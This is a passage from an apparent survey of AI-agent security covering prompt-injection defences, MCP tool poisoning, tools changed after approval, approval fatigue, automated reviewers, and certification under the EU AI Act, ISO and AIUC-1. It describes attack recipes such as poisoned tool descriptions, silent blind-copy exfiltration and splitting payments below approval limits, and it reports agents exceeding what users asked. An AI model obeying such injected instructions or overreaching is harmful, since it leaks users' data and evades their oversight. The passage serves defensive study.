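AgentDojo favours defences that fix a plan at the start. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn's own benchmark, which covers shopping, software development and daily life, require this. They are also longer, averaging about seven steps compared with AgentDojo's 3.5, and each includes a helpful instruction in outside text, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 560 attack cases.

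| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT, a plan with a checker that can revise it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter, which removes tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

All five rows are for GPT-4o. CaMeL completed no tasks with GPT-4o or with the other three models in the main comparison. Its perfect security on this test means little, because an agent that never finishes a task is useless to its user as well as to an attacker. Progent adjusts its permissions during a task, but it had trouble assigning them when there were more tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything the agent needed.

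These results are probably too pessimistic for most offices. Li, Wen and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan cannot complete, and told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. The finance question needs no change of plan, and CaMeL could handle it. A company therefore needs to know what proportion of its own tasks are like those in AgentDyn. Researchers disagree even about the proportion in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues count a task as data dependent if the planner must see a tool's results to complete it, and by that looser definition about 20 of the 97 tasks qualify.

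Li, Wen and colleagues consider a specially trained model, Meta SecAlign, a more practical choice. In their tests, it completed 55% of tasks, and 9% of attacks succeeded. But Li, Wen and colleagues used a standard attack text, and Nasr and colleagues had used an adaptive search to defeat the same model almost every time.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen present another difficulty, because the planner cannot know in advance what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents, which then use 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The plan stays safe from injected instructions, but an attacker can still falsify what the reading model sees. A fake cookie banner deceived the agent even after the researchers added several checks on the screen's contents.

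### Use in products

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that developers can use FIDES, previously a research project, in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. Each piece of content has one label for whether it is trusted and another for whether it is private, and the software carries the labels through tool calls.

AWS's policy engine is easier to add to an existing agent because it works outside the agent's code and needs no labels. But it gives less protection against the three-call leak than FIDES, whose labels let it base a decision on what the assistant has already read. CaMeL's code is public, and Nikolaou and colleagues built their extension on it.

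### What remains

*Harmful text in a permitted flow.* The employee is allowed to read a summary of her mail, so no flow rule stops the white text from making the summary false. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email instructing the quarantined model to return an empty summary. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which tracks information without splitting the agent in two. TACIT blocked every AgentDojo attack except one, in which the attacker planted a recommendation for a different hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted recommendation. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independently designed systems leave the same few cases unresolved, and suggests that these cases mark the limit of information-flow control.

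As with the mandatory policies in SP 800-53, somebody has to decide who may receive each file, and existing access lists are often too broad to use for this. AWS lets staff describe a policy in ordinary language and converts it into formal rules. This saves time, but somebody still has to check that the rules match what the staff intended.

If the employee tells the assistant to do whatever the customer's message asks, the assistant's next steps have to depend on untrusted text. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that called a tool for each instruction in the file. The loop gave the file's author control of the tools again, and two attacks succeeded with the policies off. A system can refuse such requests, restrict them to a short list of actions or ask a person, but it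 can't determine which of a stranger's instructions the employee would have wanted to follow.

### What standards say about information flow

SP 800-53 comes closest to requiring this kind of protection, through AC-4, but each organisation chooses its own flow rules.

| Document | Relevant provision | Requirement or suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, AC-4 | Enforce approved flows of information | Requirement where an organisation's baseline includes it |
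| SP 800-53, AC-4(1) | Compare labels before allowing a flow | Optional enhancement |
| ETSI EN 304 223, provision 5.1.2-6 | Give an AI system only the permissions its functions need | Requirement for those who adopt the standard, but it limits access and not flow |
| NIST's attack catalogue | Divide work among models with different permissions | Suggestion |
| Joint guidance from the six agencies | Separate reading from acting, and control what passes between agents | Suggestion |
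| MCP | Label tools that read private data, see untrusted content or send data out | Community proposal |

None of these provisions tells an organisation to track a value through a language model, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

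## Who reviews an agent's permissions, and how well does review work?

Users and administrators approve a tool before connecting it to an agent, account managers check the agent's standing access every few months, and users approve individual actions while the agent works. None of these reviews is reliable alone. A tool can change after its approval, periodic checks seldom reveal what an agent can do by combining its permissions, and users who must approve many actions start to approve nearly all of them.

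| Review | Who decides | What the reviewer sees | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before connecting a tool | The employee, or an administrator in a managed system | The tool's name and publisher, the scopes it requests, and some or all of its description | Australian Signals Directorate and partners; for proxy servers, the Model Context Protocol |
| Periodic check of standing access | Account managers and the system's owner | A list of accounts, roles and permissions | SP 800-53, in AC-2 and AC-6(7); Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
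| During the work | The employee, or someone the operator appoints | One proposed action, often as a technical command | Australian Signals Directorate and partners, for high-impact actions; MCP only recommends that a person be able to refuse a call |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to confirm that a tool comes from a trusted source and is up to date, and to list it in a registry of third-party components, before connecting it. They also want tool descriptions to follow a standard format without persuasive language, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

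### What a periodic check misses

AC-2, the account management control in SP 800-53, requires an organisation to assign account managers, approve requests for new accounts, tell the managers when someone leaves or no longer needs access, and review accounts at an interval it chooses. AC-6(7), an enhancement to the least privilege control, requires the organisation to check whether particular groups of users still need their privileges and remove or reassign any they don't need.

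Both controls suit employees well. If someone moves from sales to finance, the next review should show that she can still open the sales folder. An agent's account can go through the same review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise companies to compare the registry of agents with the agents actually running, and to audit changes in identity and privilege for drift, impersonation and configuration mistakes.

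If the company reviews the office assistant's access every three months, a token that lasts 15 minutes will probably have expired by the day of the review, so the list of current permissions could be almost empty. The reviewer would learn more from the authorisation server's rules for issuing tokens and from a record of the tokens it has issued.

Tools also change between reviews, so a list of tools approved last quarter may no longer match the current system. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which follows MCP servers through successive releases, reports that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1% by the latest versions. The share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

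A reviewer with an accurate list of permissions can still miss a dangerous combination. AC-6(7) covers whether each permission is still needed, and a reviewer who checks only that will keep all three permissions that made the theft of the contract possible. The reviewer also has to consider what an attacker could do with the whole set. Meta's Rule of Two is one quick way to do this.

### The logs a reviewer needs

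A reviewer needs a log to see what the assistant did, since a list of permissions shows only what it could do. AU-3 in SP 800-53 requires audit records to establish what happened, when and where it happened, the source and outcome, and the identities involved. For the assistant, a useful entry would also record the employee it was working for, the version of the tool, the arguments of the call, the messages and files it had already read, and whoever approved the action. The log also helps with reviews under AC-6(7), because if the assistant has not sent a message in three months, the reviewer has good reason to remove its permission to send them.

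Companies have to arrange the logging of agents' tool calls themselves. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that the MCP specification does not require anyone to log these calls, so a series of permitted calls that together amount to an attack may leave no trace in the protocol. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want logs of tool use that people can read, including what information each tool retrieved. They also want the system to hold any request to delete a log until a person approves it. But they warn that agents produce very large and repetitive logs, in which a reviewer can easily miss an important entry.

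### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

The model reads every tool's description, so an attacker who publishes a tool can put an injection there. This attack is known as tool poisoning. The person approving the tool may never see the injection. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, attackers can hide it with zero-width characters or in text that the interface omits but the model still reads.

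Suppose the employee connects a free tool that converts times between zones. Its description includes an instruction that the assistant must send all email through a certain address for secure routing. The next time she asks the assistant to write to a colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The time-zone tool never ran, so denying it permission to run would not have helped.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often tool poisoning works. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, added a poisoned tool to the list the model saw, and gave the model an ordinary request. An attack counted as successful if the model called one of the legitimate tools to do the attacker's work. Across 20 model settings, 36.5% of attacks succeeded on average, and 72.8% succeeded against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable. The model that refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did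 so in fewer than 3% of cases.

The successful tool descriptions contained a condition that triggers the action, the action itself, and a plausible reason for it. When Wang and colleagues moved injections from older tests into tool descriptions, almost none worked, because they contained only the action and nothing prompted the model to carry it out. A reviewer can look for the same three parts. For example, a time-zone tool has no legitimate reason to describe what should happen before an email is sent.

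These models are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Poisoned descriptions also seem to have been rare in practice. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six suspicious descriptions in mcp.so, a large registry. Four were demonstrations that the attack was possible, and the other two could lead a model to confuse one tool with another.

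### Tools that change after approval

An attacker can also publish a harmless tool, wait for people to approve it, and then change it. *PentestChain* (2026) describes postmark-mcp, a package for sending email that was a clean copy of an official server up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the attacker a blind copy of every outgoing message. If the office assistant had used this package, the employee could have checked the recipient of every email and seen nothing wrong.

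Changes to MCP servers are so common that a change alone is a weak warning sign for a reviewer. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised, two in five silently. Another 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these changes may well be ordinary maintenance, but approval of an earlier version does not cover them.

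The usual remedy is to pin the tool's definition. When the reviewer approves a tool, the host computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its name, description and input schema. The host computes the fingerprint again each time it loads the tool. If the two differ, it blocks the tool and shows the reviewer what changed, without having to determine whether the change is an attack.

A digital signature also proves who published a tool definition. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) lists several similar proposals that stop different attacks, including tool definitions backed by OAuth, a system in which servers attest to what they are, and a proxy that checks traffic between hosts and servers.

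| Remedy | Description poisoned from the start | Description altered later | Code altered, same description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the full description | Works if the reader notices | No help after approval | No help |
| Pinning the definition | No help | Detects the change | No help |
| Requiring the publisher's signature | No help if the publisher is the attacker | Detects changes by anyone else | No help unless the signature also covers the code |
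| Pinning the software version | No help | Prevents the change in local software | Prevents the change in local software |

Pinning the tool definition would not have caught the change in postmark-mcp if the tool's description stayed the same. Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have kept the change out, but a company cannot do this with a remote server, because the operator can replace the code at any time.

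*ProbeID* (2026) tests a tool's behaviour by sending it the same harmless requests at intervals and comparing the responses. In a trial on 18 real servers, ten gave identical responses every time, while others varied for benign reasons. After 24 hours, responses from four of 59 tools had changed by more than their normal variation, and three of those tools belonged to a weather service. Even a perfect comparison of responses could miss a blind copy added by a mail tool, because the tool might still report only that it had sent the message.

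*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a tool registry for 89 days and found that rechecking only frequently changed tools misses too many changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text of the tool's description and regularly rechecking every tool. Both measures give reviewers more to read, and they may already be approving requests without reading them.

### How carefully people approve single actions

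On 27 August 2026, NIST warned that relying too heavily on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compared the problem to an attack on multi-factor authentication, in which a thief with a stolen password sends login requests to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve" to stop them. An agent that asks for approval too often trains its user to approve requests just to stop them, even without an attacker. The log then records approvals that the user gave without considering the requests, which undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide. NIST is also concerned that elicitation, the MCP feature for asking users for information, could be used to ask for a password.

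Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. A better test is whether people reject harmful requests.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits NIST's warning, but fatigue can't explain all the misses, because testers missed about five out of six commands even early in a session.

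Anthropic sells the automated reviewer it compared with these people, and the testers were working on somebody else's project, so they had nothing of their own to lose. An independent experiment gave a milder result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action allowed 40% of the actions that overreached.

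Some of those approvals were reasonable. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they had not requested but might have wanted. However, 35% also let it read private messages. Participants had easier conditions than a programmer does in ordinary work, because they saw a plain description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount, and the whole session took about 11 minutes.

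Permission prompts from coding agents are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of harm to users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

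Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This suggests that people can still review requests carefully if an agent makes them rarely.

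### Must a person always be in the loop?

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, US officials disagreed about human oversight of agents (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, senior advisor to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted tools to work with restricted privileges under continuous monitoring and report back to employees.

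Phogat has good reasons for his position. His agency holds personal and law-enforcement information that nobody can recall once an agent has sent it outside. An official who approved the disclosure can also be held accountable for it. Fixed rules cannot anticipate every bad decision, and a person may notice that an action makes no sense even when the agent's permissions allow it.

Rojas's objection is partly arithmetic. Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or roughly eight seconds each. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 tool calls a day from one agent would take more than two hours, and the experiments above suggest that the later decisions would be worth little. Several such agents would need a full-time reviewer.

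The two officials may have meant different things by "in the loop". The evidence favours Rojas if the phrase means that a person approves every call. But his proposal could also satisfy Phogat if it means that a person sets the limits, decides the few actions that matter and can stop the agent. Rojas did not suggest trusting the agent, and said he would not want to give one his own privileges. At the same event, Felipe Fernandez of the security firm Fortinet wanted whoever is responsible for an agent to have a "kill switch". A switch doesn't require constant approval, but it helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

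### Approving a plan in advance

NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. The agent proposes all its steps, and the user approves them together before it begins. For the contract question, the employee would see a plan to search the inbox for the colleague's message, open one contract and send the colleague its end date. She could approve this before the model had read any outsider's mail.

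People seem to read an agent's plans more closely than its individual requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern how to write the software rather than security, so the higher rate is better evidence that users pay attention to plans than that they can catch attacks.

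Approving a plan protects the employee only if ordinary software then holds the agent to it. Otherwise, an agent under prompt injection can depart from the plan at the second step. Plan approval also works poorly for tasks that change along the way, because each change needs either a new approval or a plan loose enough to cover it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, a coding agent, strikes a compromise by asking the user to approve a plan at the start and the finished code at the end.

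### Asking only about what matters

Some coding agents come close to following the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on high-impact actions by running in a sandbox. They act freely inside it and ask for approval only when an action would cross its boundary, which can remove most interruptions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task in simulations with AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, all of which the agent completed.

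The approvers in those runs were simulated, so the result shows how often the agent would ask for approval, not how well people would review its requests. A company can also choose the wrong rule for when approval is needed. If only payments above $500 need approval, an injected agent can send 20 payments of $400 without asking. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, this attack succeeded every time when there was no limit on the total, and never when there was one. The office assistant could similarly leak the contract one paragraph at a time, in messages that each look too trivial to check.

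### Letting users set rules beforehand

Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action.

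The rules themselves did little harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Yan did not establish why this group was more lenient. Recruitment may explain some of the difference, since the last participants all joined this group without random assignment.

Narrower rules may work better. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash, a system that lets a user approve a tool within stated limits and reuses that approval for later calls within those limits. It handled 41.9% of calls without a new prompt. The study had only 16 participants, but 13 of them had previously used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, a habit that such a system has to replace.

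### Automated reviewers

Commercial agents often offer review by a second language model as the only alternative to constant permission prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises how little control users may have over this reviewer. In August 2026, Anthropic made such a reviewer the default for Claude Code on several plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls. The software withholds tool outputs so that planted text cannot reach the reviewer, and withholds the agent's messages so that the agent cannot argue for its own request. In the office assistant example, this reviewer would see a request to summarise the mail followed by a call to send a contract to a stranger, and could block the call without reading the white text.

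In the study with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It did less well on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. Salerno and colleagues also warn against inferring consent from past approvals, since repeated approval may reflect tiredness rather than a settled preference.

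Deliberate attacks are even harder for the reviewer to catch. It missed 12% of attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

Yan also tested a combination in which a model handles routine calls and passes doubtful ones to a person. The model correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. The testers in Anthropic's study would have added even less. They refused only six of the commands that the reviewer had let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. However, those testers had been clicking through routine prompts and might have taken more care if the dangerous command had been the only one they were asked about that day.

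## Do laws and certificates require these controls?

Laws and certificates require some of these controls, but usually in general terms. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to resist attacks, but most office agents are not high-risk. An ISO certificate covers how an organisation manages its risks, and an auditor can issue one without attacking the agent. AIUC-1, a private scheme, tests agents directly, but its published requirements set no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

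### Does Article 15 cover prompt injection?

Article 15 of the AI Act deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the April 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the system must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five problems:

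- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates pre-trained components
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The article probably covers prompt injection, although the list does not name it. The outsider who writes the white text is an unauthorised third party trying to alter what the office assistant does, and the message is an input designed to cause a mistake. The general duty at the start of the paragraph would still apply if a supplier argued that engineers usually use "adversarial example" more narrowly, for something such as an image with a little added noise that makes a model misclassify it. Direct injection is a harder case, because the person typing may be an authorised user. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025),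 in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 15 does not mention least privilege. It requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a supplier might train the model to resist injection, remove its email-sending tool, or do both. A regulator could argue that broad permissions are inappropriate when the risk of injection is well known, but would have to make that case for each system.

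### Most office agents are not high-risk

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers most obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 15.

The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these fields. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendments also clarify a grace period for systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

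An assistant that summarises mail and answers customers is not in any of these fields. If the company also used it to score job applicants' CVs, that use would generally be high-risk. Because the classification depends on what the system is for rather than which tools it has, Article 15 may not cover an assistant that can email any file in the company, even though it covers a CV scorer with no tools. Other laws may still apply to the assistant. For example, the EU's data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, and an employee's inbox contains a lot of it.

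### The European standard is still a draft

Companies usually need more detail than Article 15 gives. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to support the article's paragraph 5. Following such a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

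CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18282, defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and its definition of the indirect attack fits the white text exactly. The draft gives each of the five problems in Article 15 its own set of measures, but it covers threats to generative AI, including language models, in a single clause of about a page. The part on testing has clauses on what the attacker is assumed to know, red-team exercises and acceptance criteria.

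The draft prEN 18282 covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional cyber security to other standards. This could matter a great deal for agents, because removing a token's permission to send mail is ordinary access control. A supplier could follow the draft closely and still need another standard for this safeguard, the one that most reliably stops the theft. The draft also lets suppliers use other measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided they justify the choice in their technical documentation.

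DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. National bodies would normally then vote on the final text, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that allows AI standards to skip this vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee would then address enquiry comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a good objection to its page on language models might not change the first edition.

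### What ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports cover

ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, on AI, both set requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its affairs. An auditor checks that the organisation has assessed its risks, assigned people to deal with them, carried out its chosen measures, and corrected what went wrong.

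ISO/IEC 27001 gives an organisation a good deal of choice over which controls it adopts. The standard includes a list of controls, several of them on access rights, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. An auditor can ask who approved the office assistant's access to the contracts folder and when someone last reviewed it, but doesn't have to test the assistant against prompt injection, for example by sending it a hostile email.

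ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets rules for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The rules cover how auditors set the scope and length of an audit, check the organisation again later, and suspend or withdraw a certificate. They make certificates from different auditors more comparable, but the certificates still describe how an organisation manages AI.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls at a company that provides services to others, under criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. It always covers security and can cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also judges whether they worked over a period of months. A SOC 2 report is more informative than a certificate because the customer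 can read which tests the accountant ran and which controls failed. But SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

ISO/IEC 27090 should address the subject more directly, since it will give guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC adapted its definition of data poisoning. Because it will be guidance, auditors will not be able to certify companies against it.

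### AIUC-1 tests the agent itself

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for particular agents rather than whole organisations. In July 2026 it sent its *Response to Consultation* and the standard's current requirements to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Each requirement lists measures that a company "should" take and others that it "may" take.

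| Requirement | Listed under "should" | Listed under "may" |
|---|---|---|
| A003, data access | Limit data to what the task needs | Grant permissions for one subtask at a time |
| B001, resistance to attack | Test at least quarterly, including with prompt injections | Combine these tests with wider security testing |
| B006, unauthorised actions | Allow only approved services and MCP servers, and raise an alert when the agent tries others | Use a sandbox, and watch for changes to tools after approval |
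| D003, tool calls | Allow only approved functions, check parameters, cap rates and transactions, and log every call | Require a person's approval for sensitive actions |
| D004, tests of tool calls | Have outside experts test at least quarterly | None |

These controls are much more specific than anything in Article 15 or ISO/IEC 42001. A company that checked parameters strictly under D003 would refuse to send the contract to an unknown address. But some important measures are optional, including the monitoring in B006 that might catch a tool altered after approval.

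B001 requires a company to run tests, record the outcomes, and fix problems according to their severity. The published requirements do not specify how many injections may succeed, how skilled the testers must be, or how many times they must try. Two certified agents could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist the same attacker.

### Who runs AIUC-1?

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, describes the certification process. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and works with the company to close them. AIUC then attacks the agent, and an auditor such as Schellman or BSI examines the evidence on the company's controls. Finally, AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman says this takes most organisations four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months if AIUC keeps testing the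 agent at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a supplier's guide for buyers.

AIUC writes the standard, chooses who may audit, helps companies prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that the company has a reason to be strict because it loses money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. That reason applies only to agents AIUC insures, and only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. Companies also choose their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

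AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and that relying on a few testers or methods could create false confidence across many institutions at once.

Another weakness is that the company seeking a certificate decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. Zeltser advises buyers to check these details and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC says that assessing the underlying model cannot show whether a particular deployment has suitable controls. If the supplier had its office assistant certified with only a mail server connected, the certificate would be a poor guide to the same assistant with access to the contracts folder.

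### How voluntary advice becomes a contract term

In the United States, purchasing rules can turn NIST's voluntary advice into a legal duty. FedRAMP, for example, requires cloud suppliers to meet controls from SP 800-53 if they want federal customers.

Some US defence contractors must also apply least privilege. It is one of the requirements in SP 800-171, which NIST condensed from parts of SP 800-53 for private companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. No general law makes a company follow SP 800-171, but a standard clause in US defence contracts requires contractors that hold certain defence information to do so. They must also pass the duty on to subcontractors that handle the same information.

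If the office assistant's company were such a contractor, and the contract with its largest customer contained defence information, the company would have to limit the assistant's access to that contract. But the requirement, like any limit on access, would not control what the assistant did with the contract after opening it.

Until NIST publishes its agent overlays, a buyer who wants controls written for agents has to put them in the contract. The contract could require the supplier to give each agent its own identity, block any tool call outside an agreed list, and repeat its injection tests whenever it replaces the model.

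### A valid certificate and a stolen contract

Suppose the company holds both ISO certificates, and the assistant's supplier has a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. The outsider still steals the contract through three permitted calls while the assistant answers the question from finance.

| Document | What the assessor correctly found | Why the theft was still possible |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A manager had approved and reviewed the assistant's access | The assistant used only the access it had been given |
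| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Prompt injection was in the risk register, and its owner had accepted the remaining risk | Accepting a risk does not reduce it |
| SOC 2 report | The supplier controlled its staff's access and its software changes | The instruction arrived in the customer's own mail |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The assistant called only approved tools, and AIUC had tested it on schedule | The attacker used a wording that AIUC had not tried |

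The assessors made no mistakes, but none of them had to decide whether one agent should have all three parts of the lethal trifecta. AIUC-1's tests might have exposed the danger, but only if they included this combination of tools and an attack that worked.

### What certification does achieve

Defenders of certification can reply that this standard is too high, since no other safeguard guarantees that an injection will fail either. Many agents are insecure for more ordinary reasons, such as having no clear owner, keeping access they no longer need, or leaving no log. Audits are good at finding these faults. For example, an auditor who asks why a calendar bot can read everyone's meetings may get its access restricted that week.

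Certification also helps after an attack. AIUC-1 requires a company to log what the agent did, name a person to lead the response to a breach, and make someone accountable for each important change to the system. The ISO standards require an organisation to find out why something failed and correct the cause. A company that has done this work can revoke the assistant's tokens sooner and find the email that caused the theft. An outsider's inspection also gives some assurance to customers who cannot inspect a supplier's systems themselves.

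The reply defends certification in general well, but it doesn't support the claim that a certified agent resists injection, which a buyer may assume from a badge on a supplier's website. The benefits also diminish if the company changes the agent between audits. AIUC wants a new model version, tool, permission or standing instruction to trigger a reassessment of whatever the change affects. That would take far more work than an annual audit for an office assistant whose supplier updates the model every few weeks.

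### What a useful test would report

A buyer needs enough detail to judge how closely a test resembles the attacks and work the agent will face.

| Detail | What the tester would report for the office assistant | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tools connected | The model version, each tool, the scopes of each token, and the actions that need approval | A safe result without the file server reveals little about an assistant that has one |
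| Attacker effort | Hours and computing used, knowledge of the defences, and whether testers could revise failed attacks | Fixed lists of old attacks make weak defences look strong |
| Number of attempts | Attempts against each target, and how many targets fell at least once | A low average can hide one target that always fails |
| Tasks completed | The share of ordinary requests finished, with the same safeguards switched on | An assistant that refuses everything leaks nothing |
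| Fixed limits | Forbidden tool calls that the tester submitted directly, and whether the servers refused them | These results do not depend on the model |

Testers should report the number of attempts even when every attack fails. If attempts are independent and the success rate is 3/*n*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is about 5%. After 300 failures in a row, a tester could therefore rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. After 30 failures, the limit is about 10%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

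The report should also give the success rate the company agreed to accept before testing began, so that nobody can choose a convenient threshold afterwards. AIUC's filing lists acceptance criteria among the evidence a financial institution might keep, and leaves the institution to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

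## How well are deployed agents protected?

Many deployed agents are poorly protected. One scan of public MCP servers found that about a quarter let anyone use their tools without a password, key or token, and another scan found that about two-fifths did. Researchers have also made widely used assistants leak private data in demonstrations. Confirmed harm from prompt injection is still rare. In the clearest case from 2026, the damage depended on a token that its owner wrongly believed it had revoked.

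### Public MCP servers

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched two indexes of internet-connected machines and sent each candidate the opening message of an MCP connection. They found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29% relied on a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

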